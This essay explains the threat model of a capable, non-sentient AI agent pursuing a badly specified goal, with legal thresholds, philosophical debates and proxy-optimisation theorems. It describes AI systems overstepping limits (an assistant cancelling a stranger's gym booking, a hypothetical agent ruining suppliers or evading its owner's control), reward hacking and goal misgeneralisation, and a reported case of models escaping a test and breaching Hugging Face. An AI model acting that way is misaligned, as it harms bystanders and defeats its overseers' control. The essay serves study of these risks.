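# Catastrophic harm from a powerful, non-sentient AI given wide access and a badly specified goal

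## The threat and the terms it depends on

A misspecified objective is an instruction, score or training signal whose best achievable outcome is not what the person who set it wanted. Programmers have encountered small cases of this for decades. A threat model is a worked-out account of how a particular harm could come about. In the threat model for the large case, a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system with no feelings or ill will pursues a misspecified objective through real accounts, money and machines, and does damage too great for ordinary recovery measures to repair. The system needs only to plan well and have extensive resources to act with. It is not a superintelligence, the usual name for a system more capable than people in virtually every domain.

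Suppose an AI assistant works for the owner of a mid-sized firm. It can read and send her e-mail, move money between her bank accounts, sign in to the firm's systems, and rent cloud computers on which it can run as many copies of itself as her credit allows. She tells it to make her as powerful as possible.

She probably wanted something fairly modest, such as a larger firm, a seat on a board or two, and people who return her calls. She also took for granted, as anyone would, that the assistant would not rob or blackmail anyone for her sake or wreck the town she lives in, and that it would stop if she tired of the project. Her instruction includes none of this. "As possible" sets no ceiling, and "powerful" covers the power to ruin a competitor as well as the power to hire good staff. If the assistant treats the instruction as a complete account of what to achieve, it will rank a plan that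 makes her very rich and bankrupts half the town's suppliers above a gentler plan that leaves her slightly less rich.

### Four conditions

The threat is a conjunction. It needs all of the following at once:

1. *Capability*: the assistant can form plans that work and carry them out.
2. *Access*: it holds the accounts, credentials, money, networks or machines through which a plan can change the world.
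3. *A large goal*: what it pursues has no stopping point, runs far into the future and reaches beyond the user's own affairs.
4. *A gap*: the goal as given differs from what the user meant.

Without enough capability, the assistant fails at the task. It might draft a takeover bid that no bank will finance, or lock itself out of the payroll system. The owner may lose money, but the damage goes little further than the mistake itself. Without access, the assistant can still write a plan for cornering a market, but a person has to read it and decide to act on it. Without a gap between the stated goal and what the owner really wants, the assistant pursues what she wants, including her unspoken limits, so any serious harm that remains is harm she intended or was willing to accept.

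A real case shows what can happen without a large goal. Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a user who asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant found that the gym's software did not enforce the limits it displayed to human visitors, and booked further ahead than it should have. When the user asked it to improve their place on a waitlist, it cancelled a stranger's reservation without being told to. Capability, access and a gap were all present on a small scale, but the harm was limited to one lost gym class because the assistant had nothing further to pursue once the user had a place.

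The threat requires all four conditions at once, so it is no more probable than the least probable of them, and a defence that reliably removes any one would stop it. This offers only limited reassurance, because the conditions tend to occur together. People give a system wide access because it is capable, and they give it broad goals because they hoped to hand over the work of spelling out narrow ones.

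The four conditions do not guarantee a catastrophe either. Even with all of them in place, the owner might look at her bank statement on the first morning and revoke the passwords. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a longer list for systems that cause catastrophe by their own actions: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. (The four conditions already include autonomy and persistence, since the assistant can use its accounts without asking and its goal has no stopping point.) The paper stresses, in a caution that also applies to the four conditions, that such properties are neither a universal checklist nor sufficient for disaster, and that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest.

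A goal can be ambitious without being "large" in the sense that matters here, which depends on three features.

The first is the lack of a stopping point. "Make me as powerful as possible" is never finished, because a little more power always counts as an improvement, whereas "Book a table for four on Thursday" is finished when the restaurant confirms. A long horizon matters because, if results ten years away count, it becomes worthwhile to spend money or effort now on steps that help later, such as buying data centres or cultivating a junior politician. Scope matters because power is largely a relation between people. The AI can increase its owner's share by reducing somebody else's, so its plan can include interfering in the affairs of strangers.

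An instruction can have some of these features without the others. For example, "Keep my inbox tidy" has no stopping point but is limited to the inbox, while "Win the election in November" has a stopping point but covers a whole electorate. The owner's instruction has all three features, which makes it a useful but somewhat extreme example. Most of what people ask of their assistants is much more like the gym booking.

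### The vocabulary

Several words in this subject have an everyday meaning and a technical one, and arguments often slide between the two.

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using things like a browser, code or accounts. The assistant is an agent, and it is also a *tool* in the ordinary sense of a system that somebody uses for their own purposes. Some writers use "tool" more narrowly, for a system that gives answers and leaves the acting to people, and the assistant is not a tool in that sense. The claim that AI is "only a tool" tends to be true in the ordinary sense, but it is reassuring only if it means that AI leaves the acting to people.

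A *goal*, in the functional sense, is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, changing its actions when obstacles arise, whether or not it feels any desire. A chess program has the goal of checkmate because it finds another line of attack when one is blocked. *Sentience* is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and the assistant is assumed to lack it. None of the four conditions mentions sentience, and Sienicki and Sienicki are among those who argue that catastrophe does not require consciousness.

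The *objective* is the goal as somebody gives it to the system, in words, as a score or through training. It can differ from the system's actual goal, since a developer may set one objective and end up with a system that steers towards something else. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody really wants. Power can't be measured directly, so the assistant might track the owner's net worth or the number of people who answer to her. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for the option that scores best on its objective. An assistant that runs ten thousand copies to compare five million plans applies far more of it than one that compares five plans.

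An *instrumental goal* is something a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Money is one example, and continued operation is another, because an assistant that has stopped running can't make anyone powerful. Researchers use *empowerment* to mean a measure, in bits, of how much a person's own actions determine which future states come about. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight different futures by choosing among her actions has three bits of empowerment (2³ = 8), even if she has no authority over anybody. A *bystander* is a person whom a system affects but was not set up to serve, such as the stranger at the gym or the owner's suppliers.

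### How large a catastrophe is

Catastrophe here means harm too large to recover from by ordinary means, from mass death or very large economic damage up to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. American state law provides one starting point for measuring such harm.

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of these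 things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York began with a slightly different threshold. Its original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text now uses California's figures and list of conduct, and excludes a fall in share value from property damage (New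 York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). California's own law may still change. OpenAI, which had opposed it, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

The statutory definition only partly fits the running example. If the assistant empties strangers' accounts by deception while nobody is watching, that conduct is on the list. But if it lawfully buys every private clinic in the county for the owner and closes the ones that lose money, all under her control, the definition would not apply, even if more than fifty people died as a result. If many copies of the assistant caused harm through thousands of small transactions, that harm might also fail the single-incident test.

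The figures are also low. One airliner crash can kill more than fifty people, and societies recover from such crashes. The thresholds show when legislators want developers to assess and report a danger, and catastrophe as defined above begins well beyond them. Researchers often use a higher threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption to the global order. Several million deaths is tens of thousands of times California's fatality threshold, so two people who agree that AI poses a "catastrophic risk" may have very different levels of harm in mind.

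Existential catastrophe is a narrower term still. Chin defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's direction. All three differ from a severe disaster because recovery is permanently impossible. An argument that the assistant could bring down a payments network therefore supports a claim of catastrophe at most. To support a claim of existential catastrophe, one would also have to show why nobody could repair the network or live without it.

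### Misuse, hostility and malfunction

Small changes to the running example turn it into a different problem, with different remedies.

If the owner tells the assistant to blackmail three members of the town council and it does, that is deliberate misuse. The system has done what she meant it to do, and the fault is hers. Checking who may use a system and refusing criminal requests are sensible defences against such misuse. They do much less to prevent harm that follows from an ordinary request, such as asking for help to get ahead.

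An assistant trained to pursue the ruin of its owner's rivals as an end in itself would have hostile aims. It would reject a plan that made the owner just as powerful but left the rivals in peace. The original assistant would score the peaceful and ruinous plans equally, and would choose the ruinous one only if it gave her a little more power.

In a plain malfunction, the assistant might misread a decimal point and pay a supplier $100,000 instead of $1,000. Chin distinguishes hazards like this, where a model fails at something people want, from those where it succeeds at something they do not want. A more capable assistant makes fewer decimal errors, but added capability makes a wrong objective more harmful because the assistant gets better at reaching the wrong outcome. The opening findings of SB 53 refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control among the examples, but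 a system that works very well on the wrong goal does not quite fit either category.

The distinction between misspecification and misuse is the hardest to maintain. If the owner would have been delighted to see her suppliers go bankrupt, then her instructions matched her wishes and the case is misuse or something very close to it, though the suppliers are just as badly off. An owner who never asks how the assistant gets its results falls between these two cases, and this kind of owner may well be the most common of the three.

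### From Wiener's machines to present agents

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, described this idea long before the systems that now make it practical. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered a learning machine that would one day decide when to launch the missiles in a push-button war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He compared such machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

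Wiener also worried about speed. If a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not have the information to know when to turn it off until it is too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory's goal has no stopping point and differs from what the owner wanted, but the loss is mostly his own because the factory can only make bottles.

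The philosopher Nick Bostrom removed that limit in a 2003 essay and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclips and the means of making them. The goal is deliberately silly so that nobody will think it wicked in itself. The example also assumes a superintelligence instead of explaining how the machine comes to control so much, and critics have reasonably objected that this is a lot to assume.

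More recent versions of the threat require fewer assumptions and involve more ordinary office tasks. In Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), an agent told to "maximize company profits" may find that getting rid of regulatory oversight would help. The firm owner's assistant can send a bank transfer, whereas the machines Wiener knew could only move pieces on a board, even though they could beat their own programmers at checkers after ten or twenty hours of learning.

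## Why neither feelings nor malice are needed

The firm owner's assistant does not care whether she succeeds, but it can still work towards her success. Suppose she wants it to win a supply contract. It builds a description of the situation from the tender documents, the firm's price lists and whatever it can find about rival bidders. It predicts the results of several possible actions, such as cutting the price or ringing the client's buyer, and takes the one it rates most likely to end in a signed contract. Then it reads the reply. If the buyer rejects the price, the assistant corrects its description and starts again. None of these computations requires anything to feel good or bad to the system.

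### From a thermostat to an agent

A thermostat runs a simplified version of this loop. It compares a single temperature reading with a setting, and can only switch the boiler on or off. The essayist Jason Crawford (2023) counts it as goal-seeking in a functional sense because it observes and corrects. But it doesn't predict anything. If someone leaves a window open in winter, it keeps running the boiler because it has no other way to keep the room warm and no means of finding one.

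A chess program adds prediction and a choice among many plans. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked through its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It scored the resulting positions and picked the move that led to the best score, assuming good play by its opponent. But it dealt only with positions on a chessboard, and its programmers had coded every kind of move in advance.

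A language model predicts what text comes next. On its own it produces an answer and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by putting a fairly simple program around it. The program sends the model the goal, a record of events so far and a list of tools, such as a browser or a bank's payment system, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or somebody stops it. Unlike a chess program, the agent can work with any goal, situation and actions that people can put into words or code, and nobody has to list the legal moves in advance.

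Deep Blue's programmers could read its scores, but a language model usually gives no number for how well a plan serves the goal. Its ranking of plans is implicit in the command it writes, so it can drift off the task or steer towards something slightly different from what the instruction describes. Whether such an agent has a goal is therefore a matter of degree, which we can test by putting obstacles in its way. In the summer of 2023, Crawford thought that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had no goals in this sense. He expected people to build systems that did, because they would be worth so much money, and people have since done so.

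The assistant acts without malice in this loop, because its ranking doesn't take anyone's suffering into account. People do many things without any passion for them. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that we wouldn't normally say a typical person has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, though most people fill one out to avoid trouble.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal a system pursues for its own sake). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is a reason not to assume that a more intelligent assistant would be safer, or that one able to run a company would also see that it is wrong to wreck a town.

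A search for good plans works the same way whatever makes a plan count as good. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores in a chess program, the same search will look for losing moves as effectively as it looked for winning ones. Bostrom allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

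A more serious objection from moral philosophy is that there may be objective moral truths, and that anybody who fully understands them may want to act on them. If so, enough intelligence should bring good behaviour. Bostrom answers that a system could plan impeccably and still lack whatever faculty takes in moral truths. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man might still be an excellent planner. David Hume's view that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire also supports the thesis, though Bostrom's argument does not depend on it.

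This answer works partly by definition, since Bostrom's "intelligence" doesn't include moral insight. That definition seems right for predicting harm, because a system that plans well but has no moral insight is dangerous whether or not philosophers call it rational.

The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely a real system is to have a bad goal, though people often treat it as showing more than that. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a very intelligent system a goal of one's choosing, whether arbitrary or respectful of people. Developers train models on human writing and then correct them, which may well favour goals close to human ones. Bostrom also claimed that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That was plausible in 2012, when people pictured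 programmers writing goals by hand. It is much less obvious for a model that has learned from millions of pages about what people want, although a model may describe a value accurately without acting on it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker uses the gap between intelligence and goals as a reason for calm. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his point that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a clever robot need not wish to depose its masters. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.) To answer Pinker, Bostrom needs a further premise, that many different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals. In 2023, Crawford found the evidence for that premise so thin that he called power-seeking AI a thought experiment, though he did not dispute that machines can have functional goals.

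### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle disputed this in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. His objection grew out of *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980), where he argued that intentionality, the property by which a thought is about something, comes from the causal powers of brains, and that running a program is never enough by itself to produce it. He illustrated this with a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by matching symbols according to a rule book, but understands no Chinese.

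On this view, a computer is in the same position. It manipulates symbols by their shape, and the symbols have meaning only for the people who use the machine. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the distinction Searle relies on here, between facts that hold independently of any observer and facts that depend on observers. If everyone died tomorrow, the metal in a coin would still be metal, but the coin would no longer be money. A computer's "beliefs" and "desires" depend on observers in the same way that money does.

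By that standard Deep Blue did not really play chess. Kasparov was conscious that he was playing and that a knight threatened his queen, while the machine was conscious of nothing. Searle accepted that a machine that flies an aeroplane only needs to behave appropriately, and he found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human in sight. But he denied that computers could set out to do this by themselves, because that would take real motives, and such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view, a superintelligence could not be malicious without being conscious.

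One can take this argument further than Searle did. If a machine's goal is only an observer's interpretation, there is no fact about what the assistant is after, and so no basis for forecasting what it would do next year with ten times the money. An observer can fit a goal to any sequence of events, and could even describe a falling stone as trying to reach the ground. Someone who reasons that the assistant wants power, and will therefore resist when the owner cancels its passwords, may only be extending a metaphor.

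The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. MIRI made the point with the example of a person trapped on a human-sized chess board, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue can crush people to death. That person would care more about which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about, and how good it is at doing so, than about whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player. Bostrom had already called "true intentionality" irrelevant to his concerns in a footnote of the book, but Searle's review does not mention the footnote.

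MIRI also points to Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty code made millions of automated trading decisions over forty-five minutes in 2012 and cost the firm $440 million. The case shows that software without motives can act on a large scale against its owner's wishes. But it was a plain malfunction, and the code did not search for another way to cause losses once the first was blocked.

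The pressing case is a system that does look for another way when it is blocked. Here the functional definition of a goal answers the worry about observers, because anyone can test for a goal by blocking one route to an outcome and seeing whether the system takes another. A stone on a ledge stays where it is, but Deep Blue finds a new line of attack, and we can predict that it will without believing that it has beliefs. Such a prediction is only as good as the resemblance between the test and the situation that matters, so a goal inferred from behaviour in a laboratory remains a hypothesis about behaviour in a bank. Searle's argument is a good reason not to fill that gap with human psychology. It is also right about malice, which the threat model never assumed. The assistant's bank transfers are just as real if he is right to doubt machine motives, though his scepticism leaves responsibility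 with people, which is a matter for the law.

### Whether sentience would change the danger

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025) imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing its abilities. The system would be exactly as able to end civilisation as before, so he concludes that intelligence drives the risk and consciousness, in itself, does not. VanRullen rates today's systems low on both intelligence and consciousness. He compares their intelligence with that of a cockroach or a mouse, though he admits that this underrates the mouse. That comparison is hard to reconcile with models having broken into Hugging Face, but the wand argument does not depend on it, because a more intelligent system would be more dangerous whether or not it was conscious.

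VanRullen then considers how consciousness might matter indirectly, as a restraint. Empathy seems to require the capacity to experience something, and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, calls computers without it "sociopaths" and considers it urgent to make them conscious. Partly for this reason, at least two companies have made artificial consciousness a stated aim. But VanRullen points out that humans are conscious, and existential threats such as nuclear weapons have so far come mainly from them. The assistant would also need empathy for bystanders as well as for its owner, and people often find empathy for bystanders much harder.

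Consciousness could instead add to the risk. Some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking, may depend on whatever produces consciousness. Laboratories pursuing those abilities would then build conscious systems, deliberately or by accident, and danger and consciousness would increase together. This would rule out the threat model's highly capable system that feels nothing, but it would offer little comfort, because the capable system would still exist and would also be conscious. VanRullen also raises the possibility that a conscious and otherwise harmless AI could turn on people because they mistreat it. The firm owner's assistant cannot have that motive, and treating the system better would not correct a badly specified objective.

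Nobody knows whether present systems have experiences. VanRullen argues that they do not, because their words are not grounded in perception and action, and he calls this argument reasonable but unproven. Experts disagree even about what the leading theories imply. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a system's parts affect one another. VanRullen says it rules out consciousness in neural networks on ordinary chips, while *AI and Consciousness* says it implies that some current systems are already slightly conscious. According to the same work, the philosopher David Chalmers put his confidence in AI consciousness within a decade at about 25 per cent in 2023, whereas Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models are conscious now.

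The models' behaviour does not settle the matter. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) reports that when Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other, they discussed consciousness in every conversation. VanRullen thinks training on human language encourages such talk whether or not a model is conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes a more tractable question, whether a system's states could have valence, which means being good or bad for it. Valence is closer than consciousness to sentience as defined here, because a conscious experience need not be pleasant or unpleasant.

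The threat model assumes the AI is not sentient because the forecast of harm does not depend on whether it is. MIRI compares the problem to walking among bears. Hikers can learn how bears are likely to behave without settling whether bears are conscious, although the answer might change how people ought to treat them.

### "Only a tool"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Bostrom in 2014 with a blog post called "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat". He thought thirty years of work might, with spectacular luck, produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. Two years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a more careful argument based on the narrower sense of "tool" in a critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI).

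Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used Google Maps as his model of a tool AI. It scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user, who can ask for another if she dislikes it. It has no goal that misleading her would serve. Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A in a form that people can use, together with its likely intermediate effects and some alternatives. In nearly all software the calculation and the execution are separate steps, so programmers can leave the execution out. He expected a very capable AI in tool mode to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

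One reader replied with mock code in which a tool works out how to achieve peace on earth and prompts the user to press Enter. The joke implies that everyone is dead two years later. This is slightly unfair, because Karnofsky's tool is supposed to list a plan's intermediate effects, and "everyone dies" should be among them. But if the system's report omits the same things as its objective, the owner will approve a plan without having read about its worst effects.

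The pseudonymous writer Gwern raises a different objection to the proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that tools will lose to agents both commercially and in intelligence. A tool that waits for a person to approve each action is slower and so less valuable, and an agent can learn from the results of its actions. In *Tools want to become agents*, the pressure comes from the tool's advice. If an owner asks for the best plan that uses everything she controls, that includes the tool. The firm owner might ask how to expand and receive an honest recommendation to hand over her passwords and let the system carry out the plan.

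Gwern's argument about commerce has held up better than his argument about intelligence. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting existing text, without acting on anything, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. Today's agents also still separate calculation from execution, as he did, since the program around the model can either print the model's command or run it. But developers add the loop that runs the commands because customers want the work done. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument and adds that training for effectiveness tends to make models behave more like agents even when developers don't plan it. Karnofsky had foreseen that people might build agents in a race for power. He thought security measures were the way to stop them, because anyone reckless enough to join the race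 would also ignore theories of safe design.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes something between the two: advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which delivers the result of a bounded task using bounded time and resources. One service might translate the owner's contracts and another check her accounts, and neither task would require planning for her position in ten years. This removes the large goal and keeps much of the capability. Drexler does not claim that it makes agents harmless or unlikely. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he takes it as given that worries about agents are important. His proposal cannot stop a customer from connecting the services under a single open-ended instruction, and an owner who is tired of moving files between them has good reason to do so.

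### When people supply the agency

A tool with no agency can still contribute to a catastrophe, because people can supply what it lacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, could not choose a strategy, so its makers chose one over years of planning and intelligence work. A far more capable system could play the same part in a larger project. An intelligence agency, for example, might choose the targets, judge when to act and when to hide, and ask the system at every stage for the best way to proceed. Such a project could end with one small group in permanent control of everyone else, even if the system never acted on its own.

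AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* ("x-risk" means existential risk) gives a reason to expect more projects that most people would refuse to join. Large projects have always needed many people's labour, which has held back the ones few would work on. AI that does the labour removes that limit. AI Impacts also lists good replies: the argument doesn't show how strong this effect is, and general cognitive labour should speed up work on defences too.

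Most cases of this kind are deliberate misuse, but an ordinary owner can come close to them without meaning any harm. Suppose she keeps her assistant in tool mode and asks it every morning for the step that would most increase her power. She carries out the step, reports what happened and never asks about the suppliers. She and the assistant together run the whole loop, and the faulty ranking affects the world through her actions. Her involvement offers some protection, because she may refuse a particular step, other people can see her payments and letters, and she can take only so many steps in a day. That daily limit would also tempt her to let the assistant act for itself.

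## How a written goal departs from what was meant

The assistant may rank its owner's plans wrongly for three reasons. Her instruction may leave out things she cares about. The developer may have trained the system on a score that only approximates the real aim. Or the score may have been right, but the system may have learned to pursue something else that happened to correlate with it. An assistant built on a language model can have all three problems at once, because the developer scored its behaviour long before the owner gave it any instructions.

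### Three routes to a wrong objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of omission in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Someone asks a future superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person several kinds of tumour because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. The person sincerely wanted a cure, but nobody making that request would think to forbid giving people tumours.

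*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) points out that economists know this problem from contracts. No contract covers every eventuality, because its drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through remote cases takes time. When the parties are people, custom and the courts fill many of the gaps, so a firm's owner does not have to state in a manager's job description that poisoning competitors is forbidden.

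The second route is to score a system on something that stands in for the aim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes a simulated gardener whose designers rewarded it for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The more general pattern is *Goodhart's law*, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law applies to people too. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) gives the example of a university department that decides to maximise its publication count. Its research improves at first, but then its members flood the journals with variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

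In the third case, the score is correct but the system learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned collecting keys as a goal. When they put it in a setting with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The designers needed training levels in which collecting more keys did not lead to opening more chests, and a more careful score would not have helped.

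None of these failures hurt anybody, and most recorded cases of reward hacking are also harmless. Designers usually notice the exploit and correct the scoring. To argue that such failures could become catastrophic, one must explain why a small gap in the objective would do more damage as the system gets better at its job. Two sets of theorems offer possible explanations.

### When a proxy leaves something out

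Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so past some point, getting more of one attribute means having less of another. People give a machine a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine increases the proxy's value as far as it can.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the firm owner has ten units of money to divide between her firm's growth, x, and her suppliers' health, y, so that x + y = 10. She cares about both, and her true value is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of growth is therefore worth less to her than the one before. The assistant's proxy counts only x.

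| Growth x | Suppliers y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | -0.01 |

If the assistant starts from (2, 8), true value rises with the proxy until the split is even, and an owner who checked during this stretch would conclude that the proxy was good. After that, true value falls as the proxy keeps rising. At (9, 1), moving another tenth of a unit to growth raises true value by about 0.01 through the added growth and lowers it by about 0.11 through the reduction in y. The assistant moves it anyway, because its score does not include the loss. As y approaches zero, true value falls without limit, while the proxy can never go above 10. Nearly all the harm comes from the last small gains in the score, which only a very thorough optimiser would pursue.

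Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two results of this kind. The simpler one is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If any were higher, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. This is not necessarily bad in itself, because the omitted attributes might matter very little.

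Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy is very bad. The first, *compactness*, says roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either worse or beyond the available resources. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough for things to become terrible before it reaches its minimum. For any level of true value, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true value below that level if compactness holds and the minimum is low enough. This is true whichever attributes the proxy counts and whatever method the machine uses to optimise.

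Diminishing returns are the natural way to satisfy compactness. It holds if the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and that increasing any attribute always takes at least some minimum amount of resources per unit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder and more costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls, as it does with every other pair of attributes they might have chosen.

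The condition about the floor matters because the floor limits how much harm the proxy can do. If a law in the illustration obliges the owner to leave her suppliers at least two units, the assistant stops at (8, 2), where true value is 2.77. This is less than half a unit below the value of an even split, and an owner who began at (2, 8) loses nothing. Neth criticises the theorem with a similar example, in which the floor stops proxy optimisation early enough to leave a person better off than before. The theorem shows that optimising a proxy would be ruinous if the floors were low, but it does not show whether they are low.

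Neth also thinks compactness is too strong a condition. It rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, so the theorem does not apply if there is a worst possible state of affairs, even though proxies can do harm in such a world too. He proposes replacing it with *Actual Balance*, the condition that something the proxy omits is above its minimum today and that any achievable world in which it fell to its minimum would be worse than the present one. Under that condition, the simpler of the two theorems is enough to show that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

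This version seems to me more useful for judging a real case, because one can check it without fully knowing anyone's values. The owner's suppliers are solvent today, and Actual Balance holds for her if she prefers things as they are to living in any town where they have all gone bankrupt, however rich she became there. The conclusion is weaker than the original theorem's, since an outcome "worse than today" may fall well short of a catastrophe.

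Both versions concern the long run and give no estimate of how soon the decline begins. They also assume that every attribute competes with the others for resources. At present, many things the owner values don't compete with her firm's growth. For example, an assistant of modest ability will leave the view from the church tower alone because it gains nothing by spoiling it. The assumption becomes more realistic as a system gets better at finding uses for things, such as using land with a view for a data centre. The 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, records a concern about how far the results apply to present real-world settings. That concern is fair for most present systems.

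### How much a safe objective must contain

A designer might try to write a goal that leaves nothing out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to calculate how much information that would take.

In this model, a designer has a *true reward*, which scores every possible outcome from -1 to 1 by how much the designer wants it. Nobody can write out the true reward in full, so the agent works from a *proxy reward*, which also scores each outcome. The proxy might be a piece of code, a written set of principles, or a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of outcomes, which is a common way to train language models. The agent knows how its environment works and picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the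 agent brought it about. The model does not cover objectives that judge the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

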